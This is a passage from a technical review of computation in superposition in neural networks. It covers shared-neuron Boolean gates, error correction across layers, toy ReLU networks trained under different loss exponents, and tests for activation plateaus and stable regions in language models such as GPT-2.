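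Applying a cutoff to each feature first and then combining the results avoids this, as long as the weakest active strength is clearly above zero. It also needs less width for binary features: at d = k⁴, Li and colleagues give a width of about 18k log k for recovering the features separately and 50k log k for reading the ANDs directly. However, it requires a separate unit for every feature.

### Circuits that trained networks learn

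A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may find quite different ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on universal AND with 100 binary inputs, three of them active, 1,000 ReLU neurons and a linear readout for every pair. He weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally. The network learned dense weights instead of the sparse construction, with every neuron receiving every input. The weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

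For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. Let A be the typical output of neurons with two positive weights, C that of neurons with two negative weights, and B₁ and B₂ those of the two mixed classes. The readout is approximately

4(A + C − B₁ − B₂).

With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, two active features give A = 0.25 and zero for the other classes, so the result is 1. If only one feature is active, A and one of the mixed classes both equal 0.15 and cancel.

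Newgas trained and analysed this circuit on binary inputs, but the same formula can be applied to graded ones. Two features at half strength give an output of 0.6, and a single feature of strength 3 gives 0. The learned circuit therefore avoids both failures of the sparse construction, for the same reason as the layer with random weights. The classes cancel in pairs if one input is zero, however strong the other is.

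Newgas's approximate calculation gives an error variance proportional to k²/m for the dense circuit and k/√m for the sparse one, ignoring logarithms, so the dense circuit is better when few features are active. The penalty on large weights during training also favours spreading each gate over many neurons. Even with enough neurons to give every pair of inputs its own, the network kept using all of them for every gate. With ten or more active inputs, however, training often failed to find an AND. Some networks with few neurons produced roughly 0.4(x₁ + x₂), and in others the first-layer weights barely moved from their random starting values.

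A network can also do without shared gates, as a smaller task in *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026) shows. The network has to recognise the full names of eight athletes from a first name and a last name. The first solution uses six neurons with a bias of −1. Each neuron responds to four athletes, each athlete activates three neurons, and the output is "famous" only if all three are active. "Peyton Ruth", made from Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth, activates two, so it is rejected. The number of neurons grows only logarithmically with the number of athletes, so twelve are enough for 64.

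Only some neurons in a trained six-neuron network used this method. Others worked in pairs by subtraction. Each first name had a score and the matching last name had the opposite score, so the two scores added up to zero only when the names matched. One neuron detected positive sums and the other negative ones. In principle, two such neurons can store any number of names, provided no name appears in more than one name pair.

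The subtractive method depends heavily on exact input values. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on, a 1% change in the strength of one name in the hundredth pair leaves a remainder of 1, as large as the remainder from mismatching names from neighbouring pairs. The method also discards the athlete's identity, which the first method keeps and later layers might need.

Other trained networks do resemble a construction. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found output channels in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The evidence for networks with continuous inputs is disputed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) rejects one proposed example, and *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) offers a replacement.

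### Readable gates that the network may not use

When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Most of the ability to read ANDs therefore came from passing sparse features through a nonlinear layer, rather than from anything the layer had learned. This agrees with the theorem about random weights and weakens a common kind of evidence about language models.

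Researchers often test whether a model represents a property by training a linear probe, a linear readout fitted to labelled examples. In 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks reported that such probes could read the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary pairs of features in language models, even when the combination had no obvious use. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two binary features is active, so

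XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

If a linear readout can recover both features and their AND, it can also recover their XOR. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain the observation. A model's nonlinear layers might make XORs readable as a by-product, even if training doesn't favor computing them and no later layer uses them.

When XORs are readable, a probe trained to detect x₁ could learn x₁ XOR x₂ instead if x₂ is 0 in every training example. The two are identical on those examples but give opposite answers when x₂ is 1. Newgas points out that the XOR readout in his circuit needs considerably larger weights. The usual penalties on large weights would therefore favor x₁, which may explain why probes often still work on new data.

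A successful probe for AND or XOR is thus weak evidence that a language model computes the gate for a purpose. Comparing the probe with one trained on the same architecture with random weights would show whether training had made the gate easier to read. To show that the model uses the gate, a researcher would have to change the activation along the gate's direction without changing the readings of the two input features, then check whether the output changes as expected from the gate's new value. Hänni and colleagues give the same caution about sparse autoencoders, since some features the autoencoders find may also be readable without being used.

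This caution also applies to graded features. With graded inputs, the readout from random weights returns a minimum or a scaled product, so a probe for a graded combination of two features could succeed even in a layer that never learned to compute it.

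## Computing over several layers with continuous quantities

The shared gates described so far are in a single layer, and a readout uses their outputs directly. In a deeper network, the next layer computes with those outputs, including their errors. Suppose each layer adds an error of up to 0.01 to a value and multiplies any earlier error by a fixed factor. If the factor is 1, the error after six layers is at most 0.06. If the factor is 2, the error can reach 0.63. If a nonlinear step removes the error after every layer, the error never exceeds 0.01. Networks can correct errors this way for binary values but not for continuous ones.

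### Restoring binary values

Hänni and colleagues place a correction layer after every layer that computes gates, so a Boolean circuit with L layers takes 2L network layers. For d features, k of them active, and a layer of m units, Hänni and colleagues build the correction in four steps:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √(m/k) units, with a random sign, 1 or −1, on each.
2. Each unit adds up the readings of its features, multiplied by their signs. Without errors, the total is a whole number.
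3. A staircase function made of eight ReLUs rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The function is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so smaller errors disappear.
4. The readout for a feature multiplies the outputs of its units by their signs and averages them.

The new readouts still contain interference of about √(k/m) because active features share some units. But if the rounding works, it removes all the incoming error, so errors don't build up over the layers.

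Rounding fails when the reading errors in one unit add up to more than 1/3. Each unit combines about d/√(mk) features. If their errors have random signs and a typical size of ε, the total is about ε√d/(mk)^(1/4). With few active features, ε is at least about 1/√m, so the total stays small only if d is well below m^(3/2). This condition gives the width of d^(2/3) for deep circuits. Borobia and colleagues likewise attribute the exponent to the tolerance of the correction step.

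The exponent is a poor guide to the number of features at moderate widths. For m = 10,000, it suggests a million. But with four active features, 20,000 features in total and reading errors of 0.02, each unit combines 100 features and has a typical error of 0.2. About one unit in ten then misses the flat part of the staircase, and the share rises to nearly half with 100,000 features.

When correction works, extra depth by itself adds little to the width that binary circuits need. Li and colleagues give a sufficient width for threshold gates that write their outputs into one shared vector with random feature directions. If at most K outputs are ever active in that vector and the gates make Q readings in total, a width slightly above 16K ln Q is enough for pairwise ANDs with a cutoff of 3/2. With K = 100 and a million readings, this is about 22,000. Ten times as many readings, as in a network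 ten times as deep, raise it only to about 26,000. Growth in K increases the width more, and K can grow with depth because the outputs that later layers read have to be stored. Ten active features have 45 active pairwise ANDs, and those form 990 pairs. Deep circuits therefore fit only if they compute a small selection of the possible gates.

### Why real numbers have no such step

When any real number can be a correct value, a slightly wrong value is identical to some other correct one, so no function can fix the error without also changing that correct value. Rounding can fix small errors in whole numbers because the numbers in between are never correct values.

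Rounding continuous values to 0 or 1 with the function from the single-layer gates increases the error. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rounding introduces a typical error of 0.19. A third of the values also lie on the steep part of the function, which triples any existing error.

A network could average several copies of the value, but this reduces only independent errors, and the copies take up width. It could also write the value as binary digits and correct each digit separately. Ten digits would give a precision of about 0.001, but later layers would need circuits for arithmetic on digits.

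However, a network can remove errors from quantities that should be zero, since any other value is wrong. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), which looks for such correction in real models, notes that the mechanism must treat feature directions differently from other directions.

### Fitting many small circuits into one network

*Circuits in Superposition*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies this idea to whole small networks instead of single gates. Each small network, or circuit, can compute with continuous values. Only a few circuits receive a nonzero input at any time, so sparsity applies to circuits instead of individual features. The post estimates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the large network containing them needs roughly the circuits' total parameter count multiplied by the number of circuits active at once.

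The first version of the construction gave each circuit a random subspace of the residual stream and several copies of each of its neurons. It relied on small noise changing a circuit's later activations only slightly. The error estimate held for one layer, but a commenter calculated that the noise grows too much from layer to layer. According to an August 2025 note on the post, which linked to a corrected version, some of the mathematics was wrong.

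The corrected version embeds T circuits, each with d neurons per layer, in a network with D neurons per layer. (Here d is the width of a circuit, not the number of features.) D is smaller than Td, so the circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active at once. Each circuit neuron has S copies in the large network, and two circuits share at most one copy of any given neuron. To read a circuit's values, the network averages over their copies. It then applies that circuit's weights and writes the results to a newly shuffled set of neurons in the next layer.

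The main difficulty is that an inactive circuit's weights remain in the large network's weight matrix. If active circuits have activations of size 1, an inactive circuit picks up an error of about √(zd/D) from the neurons it shares with them. Its weights then act on this error. In the next layer, an active circuit picks up about √(d/D) of the result from each of the T circuits. If these contributions are independent, they add up to

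√T · √(d/D) · √(zd/D) = (d/D)√(zT).

This error first appears in the second layer, and in active circuits it then grows with the square root of the number of layers.

The estimate depends on inactive circuits suppressing small noise. In the corrected version, an inactive circuit must output exactly zero when its input error is small enough. Neurons that no active circuit is using then stay inactive, and noise can pass only through the others. Without any such suppression, each layer would multiply the error by about √(Td/D), which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits share neurons.

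For every circuit to work on every allowed input, the number of circuits can be at most about

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

ignoring logarithms. With one active circuit, this means that the circuits together can have about as many weights per layer as the large network. Storage alone would allow a number of circuits that grows exponentially with D.

Because the main error takes two layers to appear, toy models with one layer of shared neurons don't have to suppress it. This may be why Newgas's trained network could use every neuron for every gate. The network that learned to share neurons among continuous features in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* also has a single layer of neurons. In a deep network, any connection that carries a signal also carries noise, so the researchers behind the corrected version expect each circuit to use only a small fraction of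 the neurons. In preliminary experiments, one of these researchers found such sparse connections in single-layer networks only after adding noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer.

### A binary switch for a continuous value

The researchers then tested the framework by choosing a network's weights by hand. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector of length at most 1 by its own fixed angle in every layer.

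Plain rotations violate the assumption about inactive circuits. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't amplify errors, but noise of length 0.05 in an inactive circuit also leaves the layer with length 0.05. The researchers therefore gave each circuit a binary switch α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 otherwise. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

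When α = 1, this is ReLU(r + 1) − 1, which equals r because r is never below −1. When α = 0, it is ReLU(r − 1), which is zero for any r up to 1. An inactive circuit therefore removes small noise completely, while an active one passes on the continuous value along with any error in it.

The switch itself also has to survive several layers. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) would return the right answer for 0 and 1, but it would double any error in an active switch. A switch at 0.95 would fall to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 in the next four layers, then to 0. The researchers used two neurons instead:

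α′ = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

This function returns 0 for any input up to 0.25 and 1 for any input from 0.75 upward, so it removes errors of up to 0.25. Each circuit uses two neurons for the switch and two for the vector, giving it a width of d = 4.

The design handles continuous values only if they are bounded. If a stray value of 3 reached an inactive circuit, the output would be ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. If an active circuit had a coordinate of −1.5, the ReLU would clip it to −1. Larger biases would allow a larger range, but the designer has to know the range in advance.

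The switches also broke the framework's assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. Every circuit has the same switch weights, so the resulting errors could add up systematically. To prevent this, the researchers embedded the average weights separately from each circuit's deviations and added small negative weights that make the average leakage between circuits zero.

### How many rotations worked

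The main test used D = 1,000 neurons per layer, T = 557 circuits and six copies of each circuit neuron. The circuits had to perform five rotations in a row. An active vector has length 1, so a circuit with an error of 1 does no better than always guessing the mean.

The average circuit beat this baseline for the first three rotations, or the first four if only one circuit was active. All 557 circuits beat the baseline for two rotations with one circuit active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit did not beat it on the first rotation.

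Without sharing, the 1,000 neurons could hold 250 circuits of width 4. The test fitted in 557, or 2.2 times as many, but the errors grew. The expression D²/d² gives 62,500, about 112 times the number tested, but it leaves out constants and logarithms, so it is not a practical forecast. For 62,500 circuits with one active, the error formula (d/D)√(zT) gives 1, as large as the signal. For 557 circuits it gives 0.09, but the formula ignores the size of the circuits' own weights, some of which are 2 or larger.

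One of the researchers later said that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, that allows about 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. If the same limit holds at other sizes, sharing becomes worthwhile only when the network is more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. A network of width 10,000 could then hold 25,000 circuits of width 4, ten times as many as with dedicated neurons. The experiment is a poor test of the predicted growth with D² because sharing gives almost no advantage at a width of 1,000.

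### How the errors run away

The error calculations matched the test well while errors were small. According to these calculations, the mean squared error should grow in proportion to the number of layers, but in the test it grew faster.

The researchers think the failures begin in the switches of inactive circuits. Each circuit neuron has six copies, so an inactive circuit that shares one copy with an active circuit has a switch reading of 1/6. This is below 0.25, so the next step removes it. If the inactive circuit shares different copies with two active circuits, the reading is 1/3, which is too large for that step to remove completely. Such overlaps are common even when only two circuits are active, because with roughly random placement, about 74 circuits share neurons with any given circuit and about ten share neurons with both active circuits.

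On its own, a false reading of 1/3 would do little harm, because the step function reduces it to about 1/6 and the next layer removes it. But new interference arrives in every layer, and a partly open switch can activate neurons that should be silent. Their output adds noise to other circuits and pushes more switches past 0.25. Once a false reading exceeds 0.5, the step function drives it towards 1. The researchers call this runaway a "seizure". In the test, the fraction of active neurons rose well above the level expected from the active circuits alone. The binary part of the design therefore works very well up to its error limit, but beyond that limit it spreads errors to the continuous part.

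In this task, a circuit that starts active stays active, so the network could have stored all the switches at the beginning and copied them from layer to layer. The researchers recomputed them instead because in a real network, earlier results probably determine which circuits run later. They think more active error correction could keep the computations stable for many more layers, but they doubt it would allow many more independent circuits.

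### An exact construction for one circuit at a time

Another researcher responded with a construction that has no errors when exactly one circuit is active. It divides the D neurons of each layer into D/d blocks of width d and assigns every circuit an ordered pair of blocks, (i, j). The weight matrix between two layers has a separate d × d piece for each pair, so it has room for D²/d² circuits.

The input vector starts in block i, with labels that identify i and j. In the next layer, a large negative bias silences every block except j. Block j therefore receives only the input vector, multiplied by the weights for the pair (i, j), and computes the first layer of the circuit exactly. The following layer sends the result back to block i through the circuit's second set of weights, and the two blocks continue to alternate.

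For D = 1,000 and d = 4, this gives 62,500 circuits. The labels require 258 extra neurons per layer, and loading and unloading the vector takes two extra layers. The researcher tested an earlier version one layer at a time, with 16,384 random circuits of width 8 in a network 1,280 neurons wide.

| Arrangement for D = 1,000 and d = 4 | Circuits | Active at once | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | 250 | any number | none |
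| Rotations with shared neurons | 557 | one to three | grows with depth |
| Paired blocks, with 258 extra neurons | 62,500 | exactly one | none |

The paired blocks can carry continuous values without rounding if the values are small enough for the negative bias to turn off the other blocks. The construction avoids noise because the labels turn off all unused blocks at once, whereas each rotation circuit has to maintain a switch in shared neurons.

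This also explains why the construction doesn't extend easily to several active circuits. If circuits (i, j) and (i′, j′) ran together, block j would receive the vector from block i plus the vector from block i′ multiplied by the weights of a third circuit, (i′, j). The results of both circuits would usually be wrong. The choice of circuit must also be given at the start and stay the same in every layer. A language model would have to compute the labels from the text, and it probably needs to combine several circuits for most predictions.

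### Shallow and shared circuits

Language models can recall a huge number of facts and passages, which seems hard to reconcile with the results of the rotation test. The researchers who ran the test offer two speculative explanations. One is that recalling a fact may take very few steps, so errors would have little chance to build up. In the test, most rotation circuits still worked after two or three steps.

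The other explanation is that many facts may share a circuit. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" lead to the same answer, so a model could use the same neurons to produce "Paris" in both cases. Mistaking one input for the other would then not change the answer. The framework assumes independent circuits and counts each such confusion as an error, so it may underestimate how many facts a network can hold.

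One of the researchers has also begun to split the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into independent components. The simplest components are rank-one matrices, and in the early results a layer rarely had more of them than it had neurons. If this holds up, models of that size may compute with far fewer independent circuits than D²/d² would allow, and the noise that caused the rotation network to fail may seldom occur in them.

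## What small networks learn when inputs are continuous

The rotation network carried continuous values through shared neurons, but its designers chose every weight, so it doesn't show whether training also finds such circuits. The clearest evidence on that question comes from networks with one layer of neurons that apply a simple function, such as the absolute value or the ReLU, to each of many continuous inputs.

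### Absolute values with shared neurons

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Each feature was either zero or drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two neurons can compute it exactly for one feature, and a network with three features and six neurons learned to do this. They then trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features of decreasing importance. If each feature has its own pair of neurons, 40 neurons can compute the absolute values of only 20 features. On dense data, where features were rarely zero, each neuron responded to a single feature, but when nonzero features were rare enough, neurons began to respond to several.

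Some shared neurons weighted their features unequally. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), then adds half of its value to the first output and twice its value to the second. If only x₂ is active, with value −1, the neuron's value is 1/2. The second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives an error of 1/4. If only x₁ is active, with value 1, the neuron's value is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. Another neuron, which responds to positive x₁, subtracts at least 4 from the second output, and a final ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

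Elhage and colleagues called this pattern asymmetric superposition. It protects one feature from interference and corrects the interference in the other, but only because the output passes through a ReLU. They could not measure how much computation the sharing added, because changing the sparsity changes the task, and losses on different tasks are not comparable.

### The dispute over 100 ReLUs and 50 neurons

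In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection supplied the x, so the neurons seemed to have only the ReLUs left to compute. If each neuron handles one feature, the network computes 50 ReLUs perfectly and misses the other 50. A missed feature has an average loss of 1/6 when it is active, so the baseline is an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all features alike. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

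The residual connection had changed the task, however, as Bhagat and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivered Gx instead of x, where G is the matrix of overlaps. The neurons had to make up the difference, and their real target was

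ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − G.

With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. Random matrices worked about as well as the original M, and the loss fell as their entries grew, until their typical size reached about 0.03. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with M and then continued training it without M, its loss immediately returned to the baseline.

Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single training runs, without error bars. But the result at M = 0 does not depend on the run. The output is a weighted sum of 50 neurons, so it always lies in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space. Whatever part of the target lies outside that subspace becomes error. The target values are independent and have equal variance, so no such subspace can capture more than half of the variance. The loss per active feature is therefore at least

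1/12 − p/32,

where the small second term is the most that the network can gain from the features' nonzero average. For p = 0.02 this gain is less than 1%. No arrangement of shared neurons can do better, however clever it is. The earlier bound on linear decoders has the same origin.

The same reasoning explains why an apparently harder target gave a lower loss. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. In directions where M is negative, Mx cancels part of the x/2, so the target is smaller there. The network can leave out the 50 directions with the smallest targets and use its neurons for the rest. For a typical random embedding in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the minimum loss to about 0.057, close to the 0.06 the network reached. This explanation also fits Bhagat and colleagues' finding that the neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of M.

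In a comment on the web version of the paper, Lucius Bushnaq, who had worked on the original network, suggested that training might find shared circuits if the outputs were more discrete, the loss penalized large errors more, or the computation took several steps. Later experiments tried the first two changes.

### Why the exponent of the loss matters

The smallest version of the problem has two features and one neuron. The neuron can compute ReLU(x₁) and leave out the second feature. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the error is 0 when it is the first feature and 1 when it is the second. Alternatively, the neuron can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send half of the result to each output. For the same inputs, both outputs are then 1/2, when the correct values are 1 for the active feature and 0 for the inactive one.

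If the loss raises each error to the power q, the average loss is 1/2 for the first arrangement and 2 × (1/2)^q for the second, in which features share neurons. The two are equal at q = 2. At every higher exponent sharing gives the lower loss, which is 0.125 at q = 4. Squared error therefore barely favors dividing neurons evenly among features, because perfect results for half of the features make up for complete failure on the others, which they do not at higher powers.

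Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with p = 0.02. The network still learned only half of the features under squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well when the loss was the fourth power of the error.

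They measured how much error varied across features by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. If half of the features have no error and the other half have equal errors, this ratio is 1. The ratio was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten training runs, so the drop between exponents of 2 and 2.5 is well established for this task.

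In July 2026, Linda Linsefors and a co-author argued more broadly that squared error is unusually bad for any toy model of superposition. Squared error did produce superposition in the 2022 autoencoder, but that model's output ReLU removes much of the interference before the loss is calculated, so they treat its effective loss as different from plain squared error. The subspace argument doesn't apply to that model either, since the ReLU can move the output outside the subspace. The choice of exponent therefore matters most when the network's output is a plain weighted sum of its neurons.

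### The code that the network learned

Each feature's input weight is about 0.34 on five to seven of the 50 neurons and about −0.02 on the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Every neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

When only one feature is active and its value is positive, its codeword neurons become active and the ReLU sets the others to zero. When its value is negative, its codeword neurons stay inactive and the others receive only a small input, so the output is close to zero, as the task requires. Two codewords share 0.6 neurons on average. If features with values 0.5 and −0.5 share one neuron, their contributions to it cancel. With a codeword of six neurons, the positive feature then loses about a sixth of its signal, whereas a feature with only one neuron would lose all of it.

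The output weights are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The pseudoinverse is the standard substitute when a matrix has no inverse. Borobia and colleagues show that, for a given code, it gives the linear readout with the least average squared interference, once each feature has the correct scale. Because the codewords overlap little, each feature's readout relies mostly on the neurons in its own codeword.

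To test whether the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron activations that one feature produced and moved them to the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. This shows that the choice of neurons determines which feature has the largest output, but the test doesn't measure how accurately the network reproduces the feature's value.

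A stricter test was to rebuild the network from a simple description. The rebuilt network kept the learned codewords but replaced all the weights with three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. Another version used hand-designed codewords.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
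| Learned codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of five neurons, balanced and with little overlap | 1.12 |
| Random codewords of five neurons | 1.90 |
| 50 features computed perfectly, 50 dropped | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

Which codewords are used hardly matters, as long as they overlap little and use all neurons about equally. Part of the remaining gap comes from differences among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller large weights, which explains about two thirds of this variation. The rest is unexplained, and weights fitted to a perfectly balanced code vary nearly as much.

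### Shrunken outputs and widespread small errors

The trained network returns only about 0.81 of a feature's true positive value. This follows from the trade-off between the signal and the interference. Suppose that a feature of strength 1 is alone and reads s. With twice as many features as neurons, the Welch bound implies that its squared interference on the other 99 outputs adds up to at least s² on average. If the interference is equally large everywhere, the fourth-power error is

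(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99.

This is smallest at s ≈ 0.82. The close agreement with 0.81 is partly luck, since the estimate ignores inputs with several active features and real interference is not perfectly even. But the estimate shows why the fourth power leads to such mild shrinking. At the best value of s, each of the other outputs is off by only about 0.08, and the fourth powers of such small errors are almost zero. With squared error, the best value would be s = 0.5.

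The bound also implies that a network with s = 0.81 has a total squared error of at least 0.19² + 0.81² ≈ 0.69 on a single feature of strength 1, compared with an average of 0.5 for the network that drops half of the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report squared errors far below that baseline, but they measured each feature's error only on inputs where that feature was positive, which leaves out the small errors on inactive features. The shared solution is better if later computations need every feature and can ignore many small errors, but worse if all the small errors add up.

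Borobia and colleagues also checked how well the learned codes handle binary features. They trained networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many continuous features, using either squared error or a fourth-power loss. They then calculated how many binary features can be active at once with a linear readout and a cutoff still able to detect each of them in every combination. Codes trained with the fourth-power loss allowed four active features at a width of 50 and ten at a width of 400, while codes trained with squared error allowed at most one. Training on continuous inputs can therefore produce a code that also works well for binary features.

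However, much of that capacity exists without training. Random codes allowed three active features at a width of 50 and eight at a width of 400. Borobia and colleagues also computed this limit without rounding to whole features, and by that measure the advantage of training fell from 42% at a width of 50 to 18% at a width of 400. They used the same number of training steps at every width, so the advantage may have shrunk because the wider networks needed more training.

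### A network that only reports which inputs are active

Gibson made the outputs discrete instead of changing the exponent. In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), a network receives a weighted sum of several tokens (word-pieces) from a large vocabulary. The weights are random positive numbers, so the inputs are continuous. The network must give equal probability to every token in the sum and zero to all others, so the correct answer depends only on which tokens are present.

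This network also learned a sparse binary code, with a set of hidden neurons for each token. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. In his idealized version, a neuron reached by any token in the sum starts with a value r of at least c. The network changes it to

r − ReLU(r − c) = c,

so differences in strength and the effects of overlapping codes disappear. Neurons that no token reaches stay at zero. A token's score then depends on how many of its neurons are on, and tokens with all their neurons on get the highest score.

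Such a filter never misses a token that is present, but it occasionally adds an absent one whose neurons are all activated by other tokens. Suppose each token has 10 of 100 neurons and five tokens are present. They cover about 41% of the neurons, so an absent token appears present with a probability of about 0.41¹⁰, or 1 in 7,500. With 20 of 200 neurons, the probability falls to about 1 in 57 million. For a continuous readout, doubling the width reduces typical interference by only 30%.

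The trained network behaved much like this. On most inputs, it gave nearly equal probabilities to the correct tokens. On a few, it gave about the same probability to an incorrect token whose neurons were all on, and a little to tokens with all but one of their neurons on. The explanation is incomplete, because the large weights vary in size and the output probabilities are more even than Gibson's analysis of the weights predicts.

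If the tokens in the sum share neurons, they cover fewer neurons in total, which makes false positives less likely. Overlap among active features therefore helps this network on a given input, but it harms the network that has to return continuous values.

### How far the Boolean theory matches

The learned codes resemble the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues for universal AND. In both, each feature uses a small set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets for other features, and the readout relies on those same neurons. The network that Newgas trained on universal AND itself is less similar to the construction, because it learned dense weights even though its inputs were binary. Binary inputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for training to find a sparse binary code.

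The computations are different, though. Neurons in the Boolean construction respond only to pairs of active features, while the trained ReLU network has no biases and its neurons respond to single features. The ReLU network computes two functions per neuron, compared with about 50 in the earlier universal-AND example. The theorem for the construction also guarantees that every error stays below a chosen ε. As Shi and colleagues point out, the trained network has no such guarantee, and its typical shrinkage alone leaves an error of about 0.19 on a feature of strength 1.

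The trained ReLU network also has only one layer of neurons and nothing like the rounding layers that deep Boolean circuits need. If six layers each shrank a value to 0.81 of its size, only 28% of the original would remain. A later layer could multiply the value by 1/0.81, but this would enlarge the interference equally. Gibson's network has a step that resets its neurons to a standard level, though this is possible because its task doesn't require preserving the strengths. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks with continuous values would learn anything like error correction. Bushnaq's last suggestion, a task with several steps, would be a way to test this.

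## Evidence of error correction in language models

Trained networks with a single layer of shared neurons can tolerate small errors, but the constructions for deep networks need to remove them. If language models compute with many shared directions over dozens of layers, they should suppress small disturbances, such as interference. They should also suppress a disturbance less when it lies along a feature direction, because it could then be a real signal. Researchers have tested both predictions by changing a model's activation vector partway through the network and measuring how much the later activations or the output change.

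### Activation plateaus

In the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel describe early tests on GPT-2 Small. Heimersheim took the activation vector at the last position of a ten-token text, near the start of the network, and rotated it in a random direction. He used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. They barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When he started instead from an artificial vector, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately.

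A random 40-degree rotation changes an activation vector a lot overall but typically changes any single feature only slightly. Activation vectors at this point in GPT-2 have a length of about 56, so the rotation adds a component of length 36. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random component of this length typically changes the reading along a given direction by 36/√768 ≈ 1.3, while a component of the same length along one feature's direction would change that feature's reading by 36. If the model removes small errors from each inactive feature, it should therefore tolerate the random component much better than the one along a feature's direction.

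To test the second prediction, Heimersheim used the direction from one real activation to another as a stand-in for a few hundred feature directions. The model's predictions changed earlier along these directions than along random ones. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later found a flaw in this comparison. Moving from x toward y gives (1 − t)x + ty, which weakens every feature active in x as well as adding those active in y. When they instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, directions from real and artificial activations had nearly the same average effect. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report that he was less confident in the result.

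Results for directions from sparse autoencoders were also inconclusive. These directions all changed GPT-2's predictions more than fully random directions did. Compared with the fairer baseline, some had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many latents it activated at once. The plateaus still appeared with the fairer baseline, but the evidence that feature directions were special no longer held.

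### Stable regions

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted the activation just after the first layer in a straight line from one real activation to another. They measured how far the final activation had moved, as a fraction of its total change. In Qwen2-0.5B, they compared "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same text ending in "in" instead of "very". The final activation changed little at first, then jumped, then changed little again. When the two texts ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed almost linearly.

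They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. Untrained OLMo models gave nearly straight lines. The jumps sharpened during training, and they kept sharpening for longer in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B showed smooth gradients before training and distinct regions with sharp borders afterwards.

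These stable regions are much larger than the pieces into which a network's neurons divide activation space by switching on and off. Hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign along a path that usually crossed only one visible border. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception.

### Activations built from latents

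If each feature has its own correction step, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau around it. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues tested this with artificial activations in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). They made the simpler ones by replacing each active latent of a real activation with another that was active about equally often. For the structured ones, they also tried to preserve the overlaps between the strongest latent and the others.

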